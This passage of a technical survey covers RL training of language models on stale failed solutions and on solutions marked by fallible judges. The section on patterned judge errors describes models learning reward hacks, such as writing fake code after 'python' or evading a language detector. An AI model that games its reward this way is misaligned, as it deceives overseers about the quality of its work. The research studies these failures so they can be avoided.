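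They explain this by how fast each method can move probability between responses. Imitation spreads the model's probability over all the responses in its data, whereas a penalty can quickly take probability away from a particular response. The explanation also fits the later collapses, since moving probability this quickly does damage once there is nothing useful left to move. Most work since then has looked for ways to keep the penalty while reusing samples.

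### Letting the penalty fade

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), by Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, makes the penalty on a stored failure fade as it would with fresh samples. Write μ for the model that wrote the samples and π for the model in training. With rewards of ±1, the update is

$$\nabla J_{\text{TOPR}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],\qquad w(y)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }y\text{ is right,}\\ \min\big(1,\ \pi(y)/\mu(y)\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

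Suppose the older model wrote a wrong answer 60% of the time and the current one writes it 1% of the time. The weight is 1/60, so each penalty shrinks from 0.99 to 0.0165. The answer makes up 60% of the stored samples, so the average penalty across them is 0.0099, the same as with fresh sampling. Right solutions keep their full weight, so the model can still learn quickly from successes it has become unlikely to write. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective has an upper limit, and that it would have none if the weight on failures could not fall to zero.

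In one experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and was then trained in a single pass over them. With plain REINFORCE, the model improved at first but by the end produced mostly degenerate text. PPO made little progress because it stops updating on a sample once the sample's probability has moved too far. DPO did better than both, and TOPR did best. Training on the successes alone was stable but clearly less accurate than TOPR.

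TOPR worked best when successes had only 10–20% of the total weight. At that share, the model tended to lower the probability of most stored solutions, including the right ones. TOPR could recover because it keeps right solutions at full weight, but a variant that also reduced the weight of unlikely successes could not. In repeated rounds on GSM8K, keeping one success per problem and filling the rest of the data with failures gave 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for a random selection. This method worked less well in early rounds on MATH, when the model had few successes.

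These solutions were at most 512 tokens long, and the method may behave differently on longer ones because the weight π/μ is a product of per-token ratios. If every token in a 500-token solution becomes 1% less likely, the weight drops to 0.007. In an 8,000-token solution, a fall of 0.1% per token reduces it to 0.0003. The penalty would then almost vanish after very little training, which is safe but wastes most of the information in the failed solution.

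Huo and colleagues avoid this dependence on length by using the average surprisal per token, D, which is the mean of −log π over the response. Their method, DRPO, multiplies the penalty by

$$\omega(D)=\exp\!\left(-\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{D-\tau}{c}\right)\right).$$

The penalty keeps its full strength until D reaches the threshold τ and then fades at a rate set by λ and c. The test task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct trained on one fixed set of right and wrong answers for about 1,200 updates, with no new samples. The figures are averages over the last part of training.

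| Method | Pass@8 | Valid expressions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.48% | 66.24% |
| Lowered baseline (AsymRE) | 14.38% | 99.48% |
| A variant of TOPR | 14.41% | 99.14% |
| DRPO | 15.72% | 99.40% |

Training on the right answers alone reached 14.0% in the tuning runs, so even the best use of stale negatives added less than two points. DPO started from a model already trained on the task, and that model lost much of its ability.

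### Lowering the baseline

A simpler option is to change how much failures count from the outset. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a fixed baseline V from the reward and apply no correction for the age of the sample:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\log\pi(y)\big].$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, the model learns only from successes when the baseline V is 0 and only from failures when V is 1. The choice of V doesn't change the average update when training is on-policy, but it determines the final policy when training is off-policy.

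Their main theorem gives that endpoint for a model that can set the probability of each response separately. Let V^μ be the average reward of the stored samples. As long as V is below V^μ, the new model does at least as well as the old one and can keep several responses. Once V reaches V^μ, the model usually ends up with a single response. Suppose the old model wrote one right solution 40% of the time, another 20%, and a wrong one 40%, so V^μ = 0.6. The formula gives these final probabilities.

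| Baseline V | First right solution | Second right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Every baseline in the table eliminates the wrong solution. The higher ones also eliminate a right solution just because the old model wrote it less often. GRPO's baseline is the group average, which estimates V^μ, so reusing samples without clipping would put GRPO at the tipping point. Arnal and colleagues warn that losing variety is particularly harmful for language models, which then overfit their training problems. Very low baselines make the model improve more slowly.

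The right weight on failures depends on whether the method has a way to stop penalising them. The advice above to favour successes suits a fixed baseline, where a stored failure keeps its weight however unlikely it has become, so the successes have to be strong enough to balance it permanently. TOPR's penalties fade, so they can start out strong, which is consistent with its best results coming from a 10–20% share of successes.

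Arnal and colleagues also trained Llama 8B and Qwen 3B models and found that a low baseline worked better off-policy. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) separately reports that, with off-policy samples, the lowered baseline averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics tests and GRPO averaged 46.4%. The lowered baseline scored higher on MATH500, GSM8K and two other tests, while GRPO scored higher on AMC23 (63.3% to 58.8%) and both AIME tests (18.5% to 14.2% on AIME 2025).

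### What the lower baseline adds

If r̄ is the average reward of the group and training lowers the baseline from r̄ to r̄ − δ, the objective splits into two parts:

$$\big(r-(\bar r-\delta)\big)\log\pi(y)=(r-\bar r)\log\pi(y)+\delta\,\log\pi(y).$$

The first part is the ordinary group-relative update, and the second trains the model to imitate every stored sample, right or wrong. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed this out in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* and showed that the second part approximates a penalty for moving away from the model that generated the samples.

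Lowering the baseline makes the model imitate its own failures on hard problems. With δ = 0.25 and six right solutions out of eight, each failure has a weight of −0.5 instead of −0.75. With one right solution out of eight, each failure has a weight of +0.125, so the model imitates it. When all eight are wrong, GRPO skips the problem, but with the lowered baseline the model imitates all eight with a weight of 0.25. This keeps the model close to its earlier version, which limits the damage from other updates, but it teaches the model nothing new about the problem.

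Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, explain when this is justified. They ask which updates leave the best possible model unchanged when the samples come from another model, and find two kinds. One weights each solution by the full ratio π/μ, whose variance usually grows exponentially with length. The other adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model and uses the right baseline. The quantity that training compares with the baseline is then

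$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second term raises this quantity as a failed solution becomes less likely. At the optimum the quantity is the same for every solution, so its difference from the group average is zero and training stops changing the solutions' probabilities, however old the samples are. With β = 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0, this happens when the odds of a right solution against a wrong one have risen about 22,000-fold. Without the reference penalty, subtracting the group average does not set a point at which training stops making a stale failure less likely.

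Cao and colleagues then add the lowered baseline to this update and prove that it acts as a form of caution. The extra imitation keeps training from drifting towards responses that look good only because the data contains no evidence against them. With this change, their guarantee requires the stored samples to cover only what a good model would write, rather than whatever any candidate model might write, and the trained model does nearly as well as that good model. In their theorem, δ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of problems, so a large data set needs only a slight shift. The theorem applies to the best solution of the objective under idealised conditions and does not establish how close a real training run will get to that solution.

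### Clipping and dropping failures

Like RAFT++, GRPO uses probability ratios and clipping, and Yao and colleagues tested which of the two protects it from stale samples. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, removing the ratios made almost no difference, but plain REINFORCE collapsed without clipping.

The usual limit stops the penalty on a token in a wrong solution once the token's probability has fallen by 20%. Yao and colleagues allowed a fall of 60%, and let tokens in right solutions triple in probability instead of rising by only 20%. The model learned faster and stayed stable, even when the sampling model was updated only once every 16 steps and training lagged eight steps behind sampling. When all the samples came from the initial model, however, the model learned faster but training was less stable.

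They also tried discarding some of the failures when a group contains too many. For the remaining set S, the update is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}(r_i-\bar r_S)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x),$$

where the average r̄_S is taken over S alone. This does not weaken the penalty on the failures that remain. With two right and six wrong solutions, each failure has a weight of −0.25. Dropping four of the failures raises the average reward from 0.25 to 0.5, so each remaining failure has a weight of −0.5. What changes is the mix, since the model now sees as many successes as failures. On GSM8K, the method performed about as well as the wider clipping, with both fresh and stale samples. It has no limit on how often it can penalise the same failure, however, so it offers less protection than clipping if samples are reused for long.

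### A teacher's wrong solutions

A failure can also be off-policy because another model wrote it. Xu and colleagues used solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They first fine-tuned it on 78,000 right solutions, then trained on 53,000 pairs of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Their method, Reinforcement Distillation (REDI), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{|y^-|}\right],\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

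With α = 0, the model only imitates right solutions, and with α = 1, right and wrong solutions have equal weight. Xu and colleagues found that equal weights could match a carefully tuned DPO but made training prone to collapse at higher learning rates. Giving wrong solutions a smaller weight made training more stable and the model more accurate. The figures below are averages over 16 attempts per problem.

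| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC23 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solutions only | 80.4% | 21.9% | 57.5% | 45.8% |
| REDI | 83.1% | 28.1% | 62.4% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.2% | 28.3% | 62.1% | 48.6% |

The last model trained on 800,000 solutions, about six times as many examples as REDI used. Accuracy from imitation alone levelled off after about five passes through the data, so more passes would probably not have produced REDI's gain.

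Arnal and colleagues argue that a model has little to learn from another model's failures, because it might never have made those mistakes. REDI's first stage may explain why learning from R1's failures still worked. After imitating tens of thousands of R1's solutions, the student writes more like R1 and is more likely to make similar errors. The loss has no lower limit, so it stopped penalizing the failures only because training ended, after one pass over the pairs with the learning rate reduced to zero by the end. REDI is therefore good evidence that a model can use each stale failure once, but not that it can use them repeatedly.

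### Asynchronous training

In large training runs, some machines generate solutions while others update the model. Waiting for every batch to finish would leave hardware idle, so asynchronous systems keep training on samples from slightly older versions of the model. To correct for this age difference, the system normally has to record each token's probability at sampling and match it to the model version that produced it.

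In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 4,000 MATH problems without those records, using group-relative rewards and only the current model's probabilities. Without further safeguards, all three runs reached high rewards and then collapsed. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapses to stale failures, whose log-probabilities had become so negative that they dominated the loss.

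They tested two remedies. Scaled Policy Optimization (SPO) multiplies every penalty by 0.2. ASymPO divides the update for each response by its average surprisal per token. A token with a probability of 0.74 has a surprisal of 0.3, so in a response made up of such tokens, the division raises the push from 0.26 to 0.86. If the tokens instead have a probability of 0.01, their surprisal is 4.6 and the push falls from 0.99 to 0.22. The penalty therefore weakens as failures become less likely, though far more slowly than under TOPR. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

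| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| GRPO with recorded probabilities | 37.45% | 30.84% | 45.52% |
| SPO | 36.41% | 29.61% | 45.45% |
| ASymPO | 36.98% | 31.70% | 45.07% |

ASymPO's lead on Llama comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. ASymPO and GRPO both average 35.0% on the other five tests. Neither remedy reliably improves accuracy, so their benefit is a simpler training system. Still, reducing the penalty to a fifth was enough to prevent collapse in all three models.

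Even samples from the latest version of a model can be off-policy. Many systems write solutions using only the most probable tokens at each step but calculate the update as if every token had been available. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) shows the effect of this mismatch when a batch contains more penalty than reward, counted by token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler leaves out the third. A uniform penalty of size one then changes their logits by −0.07, −0.03 and +0.10 on average. The third token becomes more likely, and because the sampler never picks it, it is never penalized for appearing in a wrong solution.

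Such an imbalance arises easily because longer solutions fail more often and contain more tokens. In a two-billion-parameter model, entropy rose when training counted solutions that reached the length limit as failures, and fell when it left them out of the update. The two rules gave the same result when the sampler could choose any token. Correcting each token by its probability ratio, the standard remedy for stale samples, left 98% of the drift.

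This mismatch can lower accuracy considerably. Wang and colleagues took a nine-billion-parameter model that had trained with it for 20 steps and continued for ten more. Accuracy was 8.2 points higher when they balanced the rewards and penalties by token than when they left the mismatch alone, and 8.8 points higher when they calculated the update over only the tokens available to the sampler. Neither correction helped when sampling was exact. In longer runs on the smaller model, balancing alone only delayed the rise in entropy, so matching the update calculation to the sampler's is more dependable.

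### How old a negative may be

The age of a wrong solution matters less than how much of its probability remains and whether the penalty depends on that. The table shows the weight each method puts on a stale wrong solution, relative to a full penalty, as the solution's probability falls. The percentages refer to the whole solution, except for clipping, where they refer to a single token.

| Method | 100% of its probability at sampling | 50% | 10% | 1% |
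|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty scaled to a fifth (SPO) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Usual clipping | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider clipping | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Wrong solutions can be reused longest when their penalty fades or stops. TOPR trained safely for a full pass over samples from the starting model, and DRPO for about 1,200 updates on data that never changed. Clipping worked well on samples a couple of dozen updates old. With the usual limits it should also be safe on much older samples, but the model learns little from them because most of the penalties have already stopped. A fixed reduction in the penalty only slows the drift, so it suits cases where each wrong solution is used at most a few times, as in asynchronous training or a single pass over a teacher's solutions.

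Stale failures can be safe to train on without being very useful. On Countdown, the best method for stale failures beat training on successes alone by less than two points, while REDI gained almost four points from failures that its student model had not generated. The two experiments differ in model, task and number of repeats, so they can't show how quickly a failure loses its value with age. When new samples take little time and compute, drawing them avoids the need to know. Stored failures are most worth keeping when each attempt takes a lot of time or compute to produce or check, as with long programs or agents whose results take hours to arrive.

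## When a judge and not a verifier rejects the solution

A rejected solution is worth penalising only if it was wrong. A verifier with a sound answer key or thorough tests can usually tell. Many tasks have no such key, so developers use a judge, which is a language model or learned reward model that scores responses without access to a certain answer. A judge can make a false rejection, marking a good response bad, or a false acceptance, marking a bad response good. Training on successes alone teaches the model to imitate the false acceptances. Penalising failures as well also makes the model less likely to write the good responses that the judge wrongly rejected.

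### What ends up in each pile

Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good solutions and accepts 20% of bad ones. A model with a solve rate of 0.3 writes 100 solutions, 30 good and 70 bad. The judge rejects 3 good ones and 56 bad ones, so about 5% of the rejected solutions are good. It accepts 27 good ones and 14 bad ones, so 34% of the accepted solutions are bad. At a solve rate of 0.8, 33% of the rejected solutions are good and 5% of the accepted solutions are bad. With the same judge, filtering is therefore riskiest early in training, while penalizing rejected solutions becomes riskier as the model improves.

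*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors and collects measured rates. The table shows the same arithmetic for three of them.

| Source of the marks | False rejection | False acceptance | Good share of rejected pile, solve rate 0.3 / 0.8 | Bad share of accepted pile, solve rate 0.3 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative judge | 10% | 20% | 5% / 33% | 34% / 5% |
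| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 4% / 29% | 0% / 0% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 9% / 49% | 48% / 9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 15% / 62% | 7% / 1% |

Nearly all the solutions that the reward model accepts are correct, so a developer could safely train a model to imitate them. But at a solve rate of 0.8, most of the penalties for rejected solutions would fall on correct ones. Wrongful rejections do occur on this scale. In one audit in the survey, 38.5% of the 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct.

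The arithmetic assumes fixed error rates, but real judges' error rates vary. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. With a 17% catch rate and a 10% false rejection rate, 70% of the rejected solutions from a model with a solve rate of 0.8 would be correct. The same judge rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. Penalties can therefore be unsafe even when the solve rate is low. With 49% false rejection, 20% false acceptance and a solve rate of 0.3, about a fifth of the rejected solutions would be correct.

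### Why random errors mostly cancel

A third of the penalties landing on good solutions sounds disastrous, but GRPO can still move the model in the right direction. The formula that Wen and colleagues derived for sound and flawed reasoning also applies to good and bad solutions under a fallible judge. Let f be the false rejection rate, a the false acceptance rate and p the solve rate, with a score of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

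$$\text{good: }(1-p)(1-f-a),\qquad \text{bad: }-p\,(1-f-a).$$

A perfect judge would give 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the expected update by 1 − f − a, which is 0.7 for the example judge. They reverse the update only if f + a exceeds 1, which means the judge accepts bad solutions at a higher rate than good ones.

At a solve rate of 0.8, the illustrative judge accepts 76 of every 100 solutions. It rejects 8 of the 80 good ones, and each of those gets a weight of −0.76. The other 72 each get +0.24, so the weights on good solutions still add up to +11.2.

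Hou (2026) argues in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the shrinkage exactly, which would be true if errors only rescaled the rewards. But flipped marks also add their own spread, and in the analysis by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) in *Rate or Fate?*, the shrinkage factor remains after the division. An optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts for the overall size of the gradient, may still offset some of the shrinkage.

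Random errors also create updates on problems that GRPO should skip because all eight solutions are good. With 10% false rejection, the judge rejects at least one of the eight in 57% of such groups, and a lone rejected solution gets an advantage of −2.65. These penalties cancel over many samples, but they add noise, and they become more common as the model improves.

Training on failures alone removes the accepted solutions that would offset the judge's wrong rejections. Suppose rejected solutions get a weight of −1 and accepted ones 0. If the judge rejects 10% of good solutions and 80% of bad ones, their average weights are −0.1 and −0.8. With unlimited fresh samples this would do no harm, since the difference is still 0.7. But a long solution usually appears only once, so if the judge wrongly rejects it, no accepted copies push its probability back up. With stored samples, the damage does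 not cancel even on average. *TTPO* (2026) raises the same objection about correct tokens inside failed solutions, which GRPO's rewards for successes would normally protect. It therefore penalizes only tokens that were unlikely when the model was fairly certain what to write.

A small reward for accepted solutions can offset the penalties for good solutions that the judge wrongly rejects. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give rejected solutions a weight of −(1 − f) and accepted ones +f, where f is the false rejection rate. For the illustrative judge, these weights are −0.9 and +0.1. A good solution then averages 0.1 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, and a bad one averages −0.7. The method needs only an estimate of f, which they obtain during training by sending a sample of the rejected solutions to a second, small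 language model. Zhu and colleagues recommend, for other reasons, giving successes a tenth of the weight of failures. By the same formula, their weighting would offset a false rejection rate of about 9%.

### Random errors in code and arithmetic

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming by flipping test results at random. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 problems, varying the two error rates separately and repeating the training five times for each setting. One setting used the same error rates as the illustrative judge.

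| False rejection | False acceptance | 1 − f − a | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The untrained model scored 12.8%, so the illustrative rates preserved almost three quarters of the gain. Accuracy collapsed once the factor turned negative. At a factor of 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. The theory does not explain this difference, since it predicts that avoiding false rejections speeds up progress late in training. The runs may have been too short to reach that stage.

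The order also changes from model to model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract long decimals, using DAPO with deliberately faulty marks. In the last four rows of the table, the marking errors depend on what the model writes.

| Errors in the marks | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, 20% false acceptance | 84.0% | 89.7% |
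| Random, 20% false rejection | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random, 50% false acceptance | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, 50% false rejection | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

For Qwen, random false acceptances were worse at both rates. For OLMo, 50% false rejection cost 13.5 points and 50% false acceptance cost 6.1.

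Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model with GRPO on grade-school problems and flipped 10% of the correct/incorrect marks. The model kept 91% of the possible gain in one run and 106% in another, so any loss was too small to detect. Using equally noisy marks to pick the best of 32 answers, without any training, kept only 57% of the possible gain. A single false acceptance can decide which answer is picked, whereas training averages over thousands of marks.

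Models can tolerate only so many random errors, though. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had flipped rewards, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards.

All these runs trained on both accepted and rejected solutions. They show that GRPO and related methods can tolerate a judge that makes mistakes, but not whether penalising rejected solutions is better than discarding them.

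### Errors with a pattern

The cancellation requires the judge's errors to be unrelated to how a solution is written. Suppose every solution is good, half are short and half are long, and the judge rejects 20% of the short ones and none of the long ones. The overall false rejection rate is still 10%. But short solutions have an average reward of 0.8 and the group average is 0.9, so on average short solutions get a weight of −0.1 and long ones +0.1. Collecting more samples makes the estimate of this difference more precise but doesn't remove it, so the model learns to write longer solutions. If the judge favored confident wording or a particular layout, the model would learn that in the same way.

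The lower rows of the previous table show how much the pattern of wrong rejections matters. When answers in a common format were marked wrong, the models switched to another format and lost almost no performance. Egashira and colleagues even rejected every correct answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

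False acceptances with a pattern were far more damaging. The word "certainly" usually came before sound working, so rewarding it did not undo the model's arithmetic, but progress stopped once nearly every solution passed. Rewarding "python" led the model to write imitation code followed by a made-up number. Accepting the word 80% of the time turned this collapse into a long delay, and at 50% the model no longer exploited it. The initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produces fewer false acceptances than accepting them on both sides, but it gave worse results.

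Real judges have weaknesses of this kind. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve responses that opened this way. With another judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses. They also report that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than when it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Rad and colleagues used marks with random errors. At the illustrative rates, these marks would have been right about 81% of the time on the untrained model's solutions, and training with them still worked. The two experiments differ in task and model, but the results fit the view that patterned errors do more harm than the same number of random ones.

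Training on failures alone does not stop a model from learning tricks that fool the judge. If the judge always accepts a trick, training never penalises it, and the probability removed from rejected responses can shift to it.

Errors in an answer key can also follow a pattern. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers in the key with the model's most frequent wrong answer, so the verifier rejected every correct solution to those problems and rewarded that wrong answer. Most models did nearly as well as with a clean key when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong, but Llama's results in those subjects and Qwen's on graph problems deteriorated once 50% were wrong.

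*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports less optimistic results. The researchers confirmed that the wrong answers in their experiments were in fact wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, so experiments without this check could overstate how well training tolerates wrong answers. When half the answers in the key were wrong, accuracy stayed clearly below that of training on clean data, and on AIME it began to collapse after 400 steps. Five refinements of GRPO, including the correction by Cai and colleagues, did no better than GRPO itself. That correction assumes that errors depend only on whether a solution is right, but in these experiments they depend on the problem.

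Correcting the grades is more dependable. *TinyV* (2025) proves that false rejections reduce how much the model can learn from each GRPO step, and it uses a small language model to recheck the solutions that a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step, but note that *TinyV* does not report how often the small model accepts wrong solutions.

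### Penalties based on a vote

Experiments without an answer key come closer to testing whether to penalize rejected solutions or discard them. A common approach treats the model's most frequent answer to a problem as correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of these majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the marks given to individual solutions were. Rejections can be reliable even when the majority answer is wrong, because most of the other solutions are then wrong too, usually with different answers.

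In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) build on this asymmetry. Their method accepts an answer only if it gets at least 37.5% of the votes and has a clear lead over the next most common answer. It rejects answers that get less than 12.5% of the votes and whose solutions have above-average entropy. It leaves all other answers unmarked. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the test problems themselves, without the answers, and removed parts of the method one at a time.

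| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.9% | 23.2% |
| Full method | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| No negative marks | 1.2% | 37.7% |
| Negative marks without the entropy test | 3.6% | 39.3% |
| Positive marks for any majority | 3.9% | 41.8% |

Removing the negative marks lowered scores the most on both benchmarks. Removing the entropy test also lowered scores, which suggests that some rare answers are right and should not be penalised just for being rare. With 16 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems, 8.4% is about 40 right answers and 1.2% is about 6.

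The ablation shows that explicit negative marks were useful within this method, but it can't show what would happen if training ignored the rejected solutions, because the row without negative marks still trains on them. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so when the method accepts an answer, solutions with any other answer fall below average and get a penalty. The reward also includes a small bonus for low entropy. When the method accepts no answer, only this bonus distinguishes the solutions, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it to full strength. This may be why the model ended up below its untrained score on AIME.

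The method scored 29.5% on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, compared with 31.6% for ordinary majority voting. Yan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of positive marks, because right answers there can take several equivalent forms, which splits the vote. The same splitting could make a right answer look rare enough to reject. *RESTRAIN* (2025) goes further and penalises every solution to a problem when no answer has enough votes. This includes the right solutions when the right answer is one of several with modest support.

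A task outside mathematics gives a clearer example of reliable rejections. In *Learning from Reliable Negatives*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the right spot on a screenshot, such as a button named in an instruction. The model makes 16 guesses, and its most confident guess serves as the answer key. That guess is often wrong, so the guesses near it, which count as positives, are unreliable. The distant guesses, which count as negatives, are almost certainly wrong because the target fills only a tiny part of the screen. Training on negatives alone beat training on both kinds by 0.6 to 1.5 points on the two harder benchmarks. On an easier benchmark, ScreenSpot-V2, the two methods tied when used on the larger model, and negatives alone did slightly worse on the smaller one. The methods also select guesses differently, since the negative-only version uses the eight farthest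 from the key and the other uses eight chosen at random.

### Questions with no single right answer

Wrong spots on a screen are easy to reject because there are so many of them. A medical question can have many good answers, so a rejection is less informative. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with Qwen3-8B on two collections of open-ended medical questions, RJUA and CMD.

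The reward in this experiment combines four scores. One checks the format. ROUGE-L measures how much wording the response shares with a reference answer, and a neural reranker measures how close the two are in meaning. A language-model judge scores the reasoning that comes before the answer. The judge's score also depends on the reference, so the experiment does not test a judge working without one.

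Continuous scores have no natural line between success and failure. Zeng and colleagues count a response as negative if it scores below the average of its group. Zhu and colleagues note that PPO and GRPO commonly normalise rewards to an average of zero. A negative weight under these methods therefore only means "below average". If four responses score 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce the same advantages, so the worst of four excellent answers gets the same penalty as a poor one. When the answers are nearly equal, small quirks in the judge's scoring determine which ones are penalised.

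They trained the model on only the positives, only the negatives, or both. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test set | Training | ROUGE-L | Reranker | Judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RJUA | Both (GRPO) | 0.312 | 0.976 | 0.744 | 0.677 |
| RJUA | Positives only | 0.293 | 0.940 | 0.738 | 0.657 |
| RJUA | Negatives only | 0.327 | 0.971 | 0.702 | 0.667 |
| CMD | Both (GRPO) | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 | 0.539 |
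| CMD | Positives only | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 | 0.539 |
| CMD | Negatives only | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 | 0.510 |

Which method looks best depends on the score used. Training on negatives alone gave the highest ROUGE-L and the lowest judge score on both sets. On CMD, training on positives alone scored 0.239 higher than training on negatives alone under the judge, but 0.104 lower under the reranker. In mathematics, a verifier could be used to decide which method is better, but every measure here is only a proxy for quality.

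The training runs otherwise resembled those in mathematics. Training on positives alone quickly lowered entropy and shortened responses, while training on negatives alone kept entropy high and lengthened responses. Zeng and colleagues then kept one of the two weights at 1 and varied the other from 0.05 to 5.

| Weight on positives | Weight on negatives | ROUGE-L, RJUA | Reranker, RJUA |
|---|---|---|---|
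| 1 | 0.05 | 0.299 | 0.933 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.232 | 0.922 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.931 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.335 | 0.976 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.263 | 0.903 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.322 | 0.958 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.302 | 0.970 |

The two best settings, with positive and negative weights of 1 and 5 and of 0.2 and 1, both give negatives five times the weight of positives, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that this ratio is best. They treat the agreement between the two series as independent confirmation, but the two settings differ only in overall scale. If the optimiser adjusts for the size of the gradient, as Adam does, they are almost the same experiment. When negatives had a weight of 5, training reward was highest but fluctuated a good deal late in training.

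There are other reasons to treat the ratio with caution. The comparison leaves out the judge's score, on which negatives alone did worst. Giving positives a weight of 0.05 produced much lower scores than leaving them out, 0.263 against 0.327 on ROUGE-L, which is hard to explain except by noise between runs. Standard GRPO's score also differs between the two comparisons, at 0.312 in one and 0.301 in the other.

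Their own method, EAPO, keeps the weight on negatives constant and multiplies the weight on positives by the model's current entropy divided by its initial entropy, within set limits. If entropy falls to half its initial value, positives count half as much. They report that this beats fixed weights on variety and stability. FADE, from Decugis and colleagues, also shifts the balance towards failures as entropy falls, but by adjusting the weight on failures.

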